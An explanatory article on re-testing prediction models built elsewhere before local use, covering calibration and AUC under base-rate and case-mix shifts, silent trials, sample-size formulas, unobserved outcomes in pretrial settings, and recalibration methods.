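# Local revalidation: duties to re-test a model built elsewhere before using it on a new population

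## What local revalidation is and why models fail in new populations

Local revalidation means re-testing a predictive model on the people an organisation will use it on, when someone else built the model from data about other people. Hospitals use such models to spot patients who are about to deteriorate, courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and lenders to decide who gets a loan. The developer's accuracy figures, even if good, describe how the model performed where the data was collected. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that such figures cannot establish how well a medical model will perform elsewhere. Patients and the ways staff measure them differ between places and change over time. Some laws and professional standards therefore require or recommend a local test, either before the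 model is used or soon after.

### Terms

The *developer* is the organisation that builds a model and supplies it to others. The *deployer* uses it on its own patients, defendants, applicants or customers. The *target population* is the people on whom the deployer will use the model, together with their setting. Indiana's pretrial risk tool, for example, derives from an Ohio tool that researchers tested on 452 defendants from seven Ohio counties, according to a validation report from the State of Indiana. The team that built the Ohio tool is the developer, an Indiana court that scores defendants is a deployer, and its defendants are the target population.

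*Local validation* measures a model's performance on data from the target population. Florida State University (2021) used nearly two years of data from Palm Beach County, Florida, to test the VPRAI-R, a pretrial tool originally from Virginia. *Revalidation* repeats a validation because the population or the model has changed, or because time has passed. Yolo County, California, validated its pretrial tool locally in 2021 and considers regular re-evaluation necessary. *Verification* is a smaller check that performance figures from elsewhere also hold on site. For example, a laboratory that buys a test kit runs samples with known results to check the manufacturer's figures.

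A test of a model usually covers two properties. One is *discrimination*, which is how well the model ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.75, the model ranks the right person higher in three pairs out of four. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that a sepsis model from Epic, a medical records company, had an AUC of only 0.63 in one outside test.

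*Calibration* is whether predicted probabilities match observed rates. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, a US government guide for criminal justice agencies, gives the example of people leaving prison with a predicted 40% risk of reoffending. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 in every 100 of them will reoffend. A model can rank people accurately by risk but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged but makes the probabilities too low.

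A model can be poorly calibrated because it predicts too many or too few events overall. It can also be poorly calibrated at the high and low ends of its predictions, which the *calibration slope* measures. The slope is below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low, and above 1 when predictions are too close to the average.

The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the outcome. In the Ohio sample, 16% of defendants missed court or faced a new arrest.

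### A different base rate

Suppose a hospital alert has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, meaning it goes off for 70% of patients who have the condition and does not go off for 90% of those who don't. The base rate of the condition is 10% at one hospital and 4% at another.

| Per 1,000 patients | Base rate 10% | Base rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 40 |
| Correct alerts (70% of them) | 70 | 28 |
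| Patients without the condition | 900 | 960 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 96 |
| All alerts | 160 | 124 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 44% | 23% |

The model is identical in both columns. The share of correct alerts equals (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)). A doctor who learned at the first hospital that an alert means a 44% chance of illness will overestimate that chance by about a factor of two at the second.

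A change in the base rate alone does not affect discrimination. Sensitivity depends only on people who have the outcome and specificity only on people who do not, so neither changes with the proportion of the two groups. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that the AUC also stays the same, as long as people with the outcome are similar at both sites and so are people without it. Calibration does get worse, but predictably, and a deployer that checked only the AUC would miss the error. For example, going from a base rate of 10% to one of 4% multiplies everybody's odds by 0.375, so a patient to whom the model assigns a 50% risk has an actual risk of about 27%.

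*Validation of prediction models* reports that, among patients in hospital with heart failure, the effect of each predictor barely differed between hospitals or periods, but the base rate differed substantially. Base rates can also change over time within the same countries. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so by the end the model predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. It still ranked patients about as well as ever, with no steady decline in its AUC.

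### A different mix of people

Two sites can have the same base rate even if the patients at one are older, sicker, or more alike. When patients are about equally ill, their scores bunch together, which makes them harder to rank and lowers the AUC, even if every probability is right. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models with a median AUC of 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in outside data from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar people. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so more uniform patients explain about a third of the drop, but not the rest.

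In theory, if people with the same recorded features carry the same risk in both places, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated however the mix of features shifts. Van Amsterdam links this to the kind of prediction. A diagnostic model predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes. Sites differ in how many people have the disease, so the model's AUC should stay the same at a new site while its calibration changes. A prognostic model predicts a later event from features such as age and cholesterol. Sites differ in the mix of those features, so the model should stay calibrated while its AUC changes.

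The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Across 1,170 published validation studies, the variance of the change in AUC between the original study and the later one was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of those studies tested diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so half of the theory went untested. Van Amsterdam also concludes, contrary to the usual interpretation, that if discrimination and calibration both hold steady at a new site, the most likely explanation is that the site was hardly different. The result is therefore little evidence of how the model would perform under a real change.

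Patients with the same score often have a different risk in a new population. Doctors use the Wells score to judge whether a patient has a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Among hospital outpatients, the group the score was developed for, 3% of those rated "low risk" had a clot. In primary care 12% did, so a low score could no longer rule out a clot, as Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) report in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. They attribute the change to differences in which patients count as suspected cases. The fourfold difference in risk within the same score band suggests that the two groups also differed in ways the score does not record.

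A poor local result may therefore mean that the model is faulty, or that it is sound but the local patients are unlike the developer's. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, suggest grouping the local patients by how closely they resemble the developer's and measuring performance in each group. They tried this on Dutch heart-valve patients. In several settings where the overall result looked poor, the model did as well on some groups as it had in the developer's tests. In others, the overall result was acceptable but the model had serious deficits in particular groups.

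### Inputs and outcomes that sites record differently

A model can perform worse in a new population because its inputs are measured differently there, for example if a clinic asks patients their weight instead of weighing them. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated such differences in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. A constant offset, like that of a new glucose monitor that always reads slightly high, made the model overestimate risk for all patients but had no apparent effect on the AUC. Noisier readings worsened both calibration and the AUC. In a model with one input, the AUC fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on how strongly the reading still tracked the true value, and the calibration slope fell to between 0.25 and 0.43.

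Measuring more precisely at the new site than the developer had also caused problems. The AUC rose, but the calibration slope climbed above 2, which means the predictions were not nearly extreme enough. A deployer with better equipment than the developer's therefore has as much reason to test the model as one with worse equipment.

Some model inputs depend on who records them. Van Calster and colleagues describe 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals who recorded whether women with ovarian tumours were using hormonal therapy. The share of patients recorded as users ranged from roughly zero to 20%, and a follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted. Courts also differ in how they count missed hearings. According to *Failures to Appear*, a page on a campaign website about pretrial risk tools, some jurisdictions count five missed dates in one case as five failures, others count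 one, and some courts include people who arrive late.

Pretrial tools also predict missed hearings, so a local rule for counting them can change the outcome a tool is tested against as well as its inputs. In Dallas County, Texas, how a missed hearing is recorded depends on how the defendant was released from jail. If the defendant was released on a cash or commercial bond, the court issues a judgment that starts forfeiture of the money. The court does not do so automatically for defendants released through pretrial services, so *The link between bond forfeiture and pretrial release mechanism* had to use another record for them.

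Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared one model's predictions for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the three definitions, the base rate was 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%, and the AUC was 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. A new definition shifts the base rate, which damages calibration. It also changes which patients count as cases, which can raise or lower discrimination.

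Small differences in how an outcome is defined can change a model's performance. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, trained three types of model on three interpretations of when sepsis begins under a single definition. Changing the interpretation shifted the AUC by up to 6%, while changing the type of model shifted it by 1 to 5%. Much of the difference between interpretations seems to have come from which patients each one excluded.

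### Local practice that changes what the inputs mean

An input can be defined the same way and measured just as accurately in a new population, yet no longer predict the same thing. Hospitals collect routine blood samples in the early morning, so a test at another hour often means a doctor is worried about the patient. The hour of the order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result does, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. A model that relies on the hour will do worse at a hospital with a different routine, where it can both rank patients' risk less accurately and give less accurate probabilities.

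Neural networks can pick up such signals without anyone choosing them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present on 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A separate network correctly identified the source system for more than 99.9% of images. Ranking the images from the first two systems by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so part of the original score probably came from recognizing the system.

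Policing affects criminal records in the same way. Pretrial and parole tools learn from arrests, and heavier policing makes an offence more likely to end in one. A higher re-arrest rate therefore does not necessarily mean more reoffending. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes this point about comparisons between groups, and it applies equally to comparisons between districts.

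A local test can also mislead when it uses arrests to measure crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes a stylised case in which a complex model predicts arrests better than a simple one but, under some assumptions, predicts crime less well. Under those assumptions, a deployer that compared the two models on local arrest data would choose the one that predicts crime less well.

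Introducing a model also changes local practice. If staff act on its warnings and prevent some of the events, its predictions will look too high, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. This complicates revalidation after deployment but not testing before first use.

### Must anyone test, must the model pass, and what follows if it fails

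These causes usually occur together, and good average results across many sites do not show how large their combined effect will be at the next one. Riley and colleagues describe a thrombosis model tested in 12 studies. On average it predicted 1.02 cases for every case that occurred, which is nearly perfect, but the expected range for a new population was 0.38 to 2.72. Van Calster and colleagues write that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time, and they recommend a local validation study before a model is used at a specific location.

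A recommendation is weaker than a duty, and duties differ in how much they require. Some rules oblige a deployer, developer or public agency only to test the model locally. A deployer then complies by producing a report, even if the results are bad.

A duty to test a model is separate from a duty to use it only if it passes. The second duty needs an *acceptance criterion*, a result, fixed in advance, that the model must reach before anyone may use it. Good criteria are hard to write. The Bureau of Justice Assistance illustrates the difficulty of defining "well enough" with a guide to buying corn seed. A guide that picks a good seed half the time is impressive if only 10% of all seeds would grow, even though its success rate is the same as a coin toss. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of declaring a model valid once its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, because such cut-offs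 have no scientific basis. The choice of criterion can determine whether a model passes. At the hospital with the 4% base rate, the alert in the table passes any criterion that requires the developer's sensitivity and specificity, but fails one that requires a third of alerts to be right.

A separate rule is also needed for what happens when a model fails. A deployer might adjust the model's probabilities, raise the alert threshold, stop using the model for groups on which it performs badly, or stop using it entirely. The law might prescribe one of these responses, leave the choice to the deployer, or attach no consequence. With no consequence, the hospital may keep sending staff to 124 alerts per thousand patients, 96 of them false.

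## How a local validation is done and how much data it needs

In a local validation, the deployer runs the model unchanged, and the calculations are short. Collecting enough outcomes is harder, and so is interpreting them when judges or doctors have already acted on the people in the sample.

### Setting the use and the criterion

The deployer starts by writing down whom the model will score, when, for which outcome, and what staff will do at each level of risk. These choices determine which errors matter. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) reports a test, on 38,642 patients, of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model overestimated risk for patients it placed above 20%, but was accurate between 5% and 10%, the range in which the researchers expect risk to affect treatment decisions. A hospital that bases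 treatment on risks in that range could accept the model, but it would be unsuitable for telling the highest-risk patients their chance of dying.

Validators must set the acceptance criterion before they see the results, because afterwards they can usually find a measure on which the model passes. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes predefined criteria at every step towards live use, along with named clinical and technical owners and a way to switch back. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe how clinicians in Toronto set a target sensitivity of 90% for a model that uses kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants have a blockage that will need surgery. They chose that target because a missed blockage would do the most harm. Ideally, independent researchers carry out the validation, according to *Methodological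 guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of published advice.

### Gathering cases and running the model silently

The test sample should match the people the model will be used on and the point at which it will be used. UK Biobank, a large British health database, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on its data does not show how a model performs on anyone younger or older. If surgeons will use a model before an operation, the test cannot include readings taken during the operation.

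Old records take little effort to test on and their outcomes are already known, but they may not match the data the model receives in daily use. A *silent trial* avoids this problem. *STEP* (2026) defines it as running a frozen model on live data in the place where staff will use it, while its predictions stay hidden from them and do not affect care.

The silent trial in Toronto uncovered a failure caused mainly by image file format. The kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on test images from its original data. In the trial, which ran from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The original images were JPEGs, and many of the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

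Silent trials are still uncommon. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported the AUC or similar figures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patient. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants them to become mandatory for medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

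A criminal justice agency can do much the same. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that an agency adopting a tool from elsewhere may have to score people as they arrive and follow their cases. It adds that the agency risks misusing the tool if the developer's sample was very different from the local population. Withholding the scores from judges until the outcomes are known would remove most of that risk.

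How long a local validation takes depends partly on how soon the outcome is known. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London silently ran a model that predicted how long children with heart disease would stay, and collected 1,052 admissions in six months. Each outcome was known when the child went home. A model that predicts whether cancer will return within five years takes five years to test in this way, and by then the developer may have replaced it. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the target outcome, although the deployer then also has to trust the correlation.

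### Measuring performance

Five measures cover most of what a deployer needs. In the table, logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and t is the risk at which staff would act.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) | Observed events ÷ sum of predicted probabilities | 1 is ideal. At 0.8, 80 events occur for every 100 predicted |
| Calibration intercept | α in: logit(actual risk) = α + logit(predicted risk) | 0 is ideal. Below 0, predictions are too high overall |
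| Calibration slope | β in: logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk) | 1 is ideal. Below 1, predictions are too extreme |
| AUC | Share of all pairs of one person with the outcome and one without in which the first has the higher score (ties count half) | 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |
| Net benefit | Correct alerts ÷ n − (false alerts ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t) | Above 0, using the model beats doing nothing |

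The intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the base rate falls from 10% to 4% and all odds shrink to 0.375 of their former value, the intercept is ln 0.375, or −0.98. The slope stretches or compresses the predictions. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.72, people with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 83%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 17%.

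A model can do well on one calibration measure and badly on another. The heart attack model had an O/E of 1.01 and a slope of 0.72, so it predicted about the right number of deaths overall but too many among the patients it rated as highest risk. Riley and colleagues also tested a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return. Its slope of 1.10 was close to ideal, but its O/E was 1.27, so about a quarter more cancers returned than it predicted. They recommend plotting actual against predicted risk as a smooth curve, because the more common plot of ten equal groups can hide errors. For the heart attack model, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, but the errors were at predicted risks above 20%.

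Many studies skip calibration. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies of AI that predicts sepsis after major abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in only nine.

Net benefit includes a penalty for false alerts. If staff would accept two false alerts for each correct one, t is one third and each false alert cancels half the value of a correct one. At a base rate of 10%, the hospital alert from the earlier example produces 70 correct and 90 false alerts per 1,000 patients, for a net benefit of 70 − 45 = 25 per 1,000. At the second hospital, where the base rate is 4%, it produces 28 correct and 96 false alerts, for a net benefit of 28 − 48 = −20, so that hospital would do better without it. The deployer should also compare the model with treating everybody, which is sometimes better than using the model. Below a threshold of 38%, the breast cancer model had no advantage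 over treating everybody.

### How many people a test needs

Small tests mislead even when a model's predicted risks are exactly right. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of such a model, which predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. Each test had 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about zero to 30% across the tests.

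The sample size for O/E follows from a short derivation. If n people each have a chance p of the outcome, the number of events has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p). The expected number is a sum of predictions, so it counts as fixed. The variance of a logarithm is roughly the variance of the quantity divided by the square of its mean, which gives the standard error:

SE(ln O/E) = √((1 − p) ÷ (np))

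The 95% interval runs from O/E ÷ e^(1.96 × SE) to O/E × e^(1.96 × SE). The sample size needed for a given SE is n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × SE²).

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, print the same formula and credit it to Riley's group. It also reproduces that group's own worked example. For the covid model, with a base rate of 43% and an interval 0.22 wide, the formula gives 423 patients, exactly the published figure. (The software command printed in the article has a width of 0.12, which would require about 1,400 patients and looks like a misprint.)

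At a base rate of 4%, a standard error of 0.1 requires a sample of 0.96 ÷ (0.04 × 0.01) = 2,400 people. The table shows the interval around a measured O/E of 1.

| People with known outcomes | Expected events | 95% interval for O/E |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | about 10 | 0.54 to 1.86 |
| 600 | 24 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| 2,400 | 96 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 9,600 | 384 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. When the outcome is rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of events. A margin of roughly 20% requires about 100 events, and a margin of 10% requires about 400.

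A sample of 2,400 at this base rate is also enough to estimate an AUC of 0.75 to within about 0.05. The slope usually needs more data than O/E or the AUC. In the covid example, O/E needed 423 patients, the AUC 347 and the slope 949. An older rule of thumb, at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, would have required only 233 patients. In simulations with 233 patients, the observed risk at a given prediction varied by 20 to 25 percentage points in most regions, compared with 5 to 15 points with 949 patients. With 2,137 patients it still varied by 5 to 10 points, and Riley and colleagues doubt that this improvement would justify the cost.

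If the precision targets are loose, a validation can meet its calculated minimum sample size and still give imprecise results. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested a model that predicts damage to the heart's arteries in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The calculated minimum was 330 children and 33 events. The test included 443 children and 43 events, but the 95% interval for the AUC still ran from 0.61 to 0.77, or from weak to fairly good. By the formula above, 43 events give a margin of about 30% on O/E.

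### Small counties, small clinics and subgroups

A clinic that scores 600 patients a year, 4% of whom have the outcome, takes four years to reach 2,400 patients and 16 years to reach 9,600. Large hospitals can also have too few outcomes. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used records from the five Dutch hospitals with the most patients in a national register of heart-valve procedures. Over 11 years, each hospital treated 1,672 to 2,672 patients, of whom about 45 to 81 died within 30 days. None of the five had the roughly 96 deaths needed for a 20% margin.

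Pretrial tools are easier to test because missed hearings and new arrests are more common. At the 16% base rate of the Ohio sample, a 20% margin requires about 525 released defendants, so a county that releases 500 people a year could run a usable test of overall calibration in little more than a year. The 452 defendants in the Ohio sample would give an interval from about 0.81 to 1.24.

The same county could learn very little about subgroups. A group that makes up a tenth of the 452 has 45 people and about seven events, and its interval runs from 0.5 to almost 2. The test would probably not detect a tool that predicted half or twice as many failures as occur in that group. The sample would have to be ten times as large for the group's margin to match the whole county's.

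Published subgroup results often look more certain than they are. In the second Toronto silent trial, Kwong and colleagues report that the model's sensitivity for girls was 100%, with an interval from 100% to 100%. The data included only six records of blocked kidneys in girls, and getting all six right is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

Neighbouring counties can pool their data, but a good average may then hide one county where the tool fails. Some regimes let a small deployer rely on evidence from elsewhere instead. Otherwise, the deployer has to accept a wide margin of error and report it.

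### When more local data is worth collecting

Precision matters only if it improves the deployer's decisions, and researchers have recently estimated how much an additional patient would improve them. Sadatsafavi and colleagues imagined that London had not yet tested the covid model and had only the results from eight other British regions. They simulated many possible Londons consistent with those results, and many possible studies in each. A study needed 1,181 patients to be 90% sure of meeting all the precision targets, but only 522 if the target for the slope was dropped. The larger sample added only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit, so they recommend 522. If the aim was only to pick the best of three policies (use the model, treat everybody or treat nobody) with 90% confidence at a 20% threshold, 306 patients were enough.

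The weak point is the assumption that London resembles a random draw from the other regions, since a deployer runs a local test largely because it doubts that. Eight earlier regions make the assumption reasonable here, but a county with a single outside study has much less evidence for it. They also propose multiplying the expected gain per decision by the number of decisions and subtracting the cost of the data. By that calculation, a small county should collect less data than a large one, even though a bad score does a defendant the same harm in both.

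Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate two sources of uncertainty. The local sample is finite, and the model itself would have been different if the developer had sampled different patients. They built a heart attack model on 1,231 patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another, of whom 95 died. The O/E was 0.76. The usual interval, from 0.63 to 0.92, excludes 1 and so points to overprediction. Adding the uncertainty in the model widens the interval to between 0.56 and 1.02, which includes 1. Uncertainty in the model accounted for 57% of the total variance for O/E and 78% for the slope.

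The narrower interval is the relevant one for a hospital that has bought one fixed model, because the hospital will use that model and not another the developer might have built. The wider interval matters when the developer plans to rebuild the model, because a good local result for the current version is weaker evidence about the next one.

Before any outcomes arrive, a deployer can measure how much its patients resemble the developer's. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and tries to rebuild it. A network trained on the developer's patients is worse at rebuilding records unlike theirs, so the error indicates how much a patient differs from them. The developer can train the network once and send it to each deployer without sharing patient data.

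When each of the five Dutch hospitals was held out in turn, prediction errors grew with dissimilarity every time, and at one hospital they jumped among the most unusual tenth of patients. That hospital might use the model for most patients and withhold its predictions for the rest. But the main measure of error was the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. For a rare outcome such as death, that score rises with the death rate even when every predicted probability is right, so part of the increase may only mean that unusual patients were sicker.

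### Outcomes that nobody observes

A local validation can test a model's predictions only on people whom the decision let through, such as defendants who were released or applicants who were given a loan. A defendant in jail cannot miss a hearing, and a rejected applicant cannot default on the loan, so collecting more data does not supply the missing outcomes.

Suppose a pretrial tool correctly gives 200 defendants a 40% risk of missing court, so that 80 would miss it if a judge released them all. The judge detains 100 of them, partly for reasons the tool does not record, such as having no fixed address. If 55 of those 100 would have missed court, only 25 of the 100 released defendants do. The observed rate is then 25%, so the tool appears to overpredict heavily even though it is accurate. If the judge had picked the 100 at random, about 40 of the released defendants would have missed court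 and the tool would have looked accurate. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much judges know about defendants' risk beyond what the tool records.

Detention can also lower the AUC, because it removes many of the people with the highest scores and leaves a more uniform group. A silent trial does not help, since judges detain people whether or not they see the score.

A deployer can at least report how many people it detained or rejected at each score level. It can also calculate the lowest and highest possible true rates for the group. The rate is 12.5% if none of the 100 detained defendants would have missed court, and 62.5% if all of them would have. With half the group in jail, the data alone cannot narrow that range. Courts where similar defendants come before strict and lenient judges offer a better check, because the lenient judges release people whom the strict ones would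 detain.

Some validations use a clinician's decision as the outcome. In the Toronto trial, a kidney counted as blocked if surgeons eventually operated on it. The trial therefore measured how well the model predicted surgery, including any surgery a child did not need.

### Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome

The more deteriorations staff prevent by acting on a model's warnings, the less accurate the model looks when it is validated. For example, a model might correctly give 100 patients a 50% risk of deteriorating and another 900 a 5% risk. If staff don't respond to the warnings, 95 patients deteriorate, the O/E is 1 and the AUC is 0.74. If staff treat the 100 high-risk patients and prevent 40 of their 50 deteriorations, only 55 patients deteriorate. The O/E falls to 0.58 and the AUC to 0.54, barely better than guessing. If the hospital then lowered the predictions to fit the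 new data, high-risk patients would no longer trigger the warnings that had led staff to treat them.

This is the main statistical reason to keep predictions hidden during a first test. Even then, doctors treat patients they are worried about, so a silent trial measures risk under the hospital's existing care, not the risk if patients were left untreated. Once the model is live, the hospital can no longer tell from ordinary monitoring whether the model has become worse or is working. To find out, it would need a comparison group, such as wards that start using the model later, and would have to compare patients' outcomes instead of the model's accuracy.

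### Deciding

Finally, the deployer compares the results with the criterion and has to choose how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the criterion is an O/E between 0.8 and 1.25. A strict rule requires the whole 95% interval to fall inside that range. At a base rate of 4%, a perfectly calibrated model would pass this rule only about one time in five with 2,400 people, but almost always with 9,600.

Under a lenient rule, a model passes or fails on its measured ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) alone. With 240 people, a perfect model fails about four times in ten, while a model that predicts only two events for every three that occur passes about three times in ten.

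Many tests at small sites will therefore end without a clear answer, and the criterion should state in advance what happens then. Small counties and clinics could rarely use a model from elsewhere if an unclear result counted as a failure, but counting it as a pass would mean the test gives the people they score very little protection. A deployer could instead run the model without using its scores while collecting more outcomes, or use it only for decisions that staff can easily reverse. If the model clearly fails, the deployer can either repair it or not use it.

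## Recalibrating a model that fails the local test

A deployer can often repair a failed model without rebuilding it. The smallest repairs adjust only the model's output probabilities, so they require little local data and no help from the developer. Larger repairs change how the model weights its inputs. They require much more data and, for a commercial product, usually the developer's cooperation.

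| Repair | What it changes | Local data it needs | What it cannot mend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | Multiplies everyone's odds by a factor calculated from the two base rates | The local base rate | Errors with any other cause |
| New intercept | Multiplies everyone's odds by a factor fitted to local results | Scores for local people and the number of outcomes among them | Predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average |
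| New intercept and slope | Also stretches or compresses the predictions | Each person's score and outcome, for several hundred people | Errors that come and go along the scale |
| Flexible recalibration | Redraws the whole curve from score to risk | The same, for many more people | Poor ranking |
| Refitting | Gives every input a new weight | Every input and outcome, for hundreds or thousands of people | Risk factors the model does not record |
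| Rebuilding | Chooses new inputs and a new structure | Often more than 3,000 people | Local records that are wrong or incomplete |

Only refitting and rebuilding can do much to improve how well the model ranks people.

### Correcting for the local base rate

The simplest repair uses one formula:

logit(local risk) = logit(model risk) − logit(training base rate) + logit(local base rate)

Suppose the base rate was 10% in the developer's data and is 4% locally. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the adjusted log-odds are −1.386 + 2.197 − 3.178 = −2.367, which is a risk of about 8.6%. The same calculation in odds is 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094.

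The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A person's odds of the outcome are the base-rate odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common that person's features are among people with the outcome than among people without it. The correction replaces the base rate but keeps the ratio, so it assumes that people with the outcome have the same mix of features at both sites, and that people without it do too.

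That assumption fails if the base rate is higher because local people have more of the risk factors the model records. The model then already predicts a higher average risk, so the correction counts the difference twice. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Mortality was 24% in the developer's data and 34% in a European survey of 822 patients. The correction would have added 0.49 to every logit, raising a predicted risk of 34% to 46%, but the right adjustment was −0.01.

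The formula can also correct too little. One model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to do harm) was developed on clinical patients, 20% of whom had an indolent cancer. Among 278 men whose cancers were found through screening, 49% had an indolent cancer. The formula gives a shift of +1.35, but the model needed +2.58. The model's predictors must have made indolent cancer look less likely in the screened men than in the clinical patients.

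The formula would have come close in two other cases. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested models on stroke patients, where the rate of death or dependency fell from 80% to 55%, and on sepsis patients, where mortality rose from 4.9% to 19%. For stroke, the formula gives a shift of −1.19, and the models typically needed −1.1 to −1.5. For sepsis, it gives +1.52, and they typically needed +1.2 to +1.5. The sepsis models used only age, sex and the number of the septic episode, so their predictions could hardly reflect that the new patients were sicker. A deployer can check for double counting by comparing the model's average prediction for local people with the local base rate. If the two already match, the model needs no correction.

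### Why the AUC stays the same

Fitting a new intercept includes that check, because it finds the factor that makes the predicted number of events equal the observed number. Chang, Chou and Tsai describe a typical case for a new intercept in *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City*. A European score for survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital ranked Taiwanese patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78. But its calibration intercept was +0.71, meaning the odds of survival were about twice as high as predicted.

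A new intercept would leave that AUC at 0.78, because adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, never changes which of two people has the higher score. The prostate model's AUC was 0.75 both before and after recalibration.

Flexible methods also preserve the model's ranking, except that they can create ties. Isotonic regression, a common one, fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. People on the same step get the same risk even if the model ranked them differently, and these ties can affect the AUC slightly. Separate corrections for men and women can affect it more, since they may change how men rank relative to women.

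Recalibration cannot fix a model that ranks local people little better than chance. It would move nearly every prediction close to the base rate, and the probabilities would be right but useless for choosing whom to treat. Recalibration also cannot separate people who share a score. If a model gives 20% to two equally large groups whose real risks are 10% and 30%, it is well calibrated on average, but any recalibration would still give both groups the same risk.

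### How much data recalibration needs

Ebrahim tested recalibration with small local samples in a simulation, where the true risk of every patient is known. The simulation included logistic regression and three tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many simulated tables. Ebrahim compared no recalibration, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and isotonic regression, using local samples of 100 and 500. The main measure was the average gap between predicted and true risk.

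For models built on 500 patients, every recalibration method made calibration worse when fitted to only 100 local patients. In one scenario with a base rate of 10%, fitting a new intercept and slope increased a foundation model's average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With 500 local patients, adjusting the intercept, alone or with the slope, left the error about the same or slightly lower. It helped a lot only where the model was already poor, as with a logistic regression built on 200 patients at a base rate of 3%, whose error fell from 1.9 to 0.8 points. Isotonic regression was the worst method at both sample sizes.

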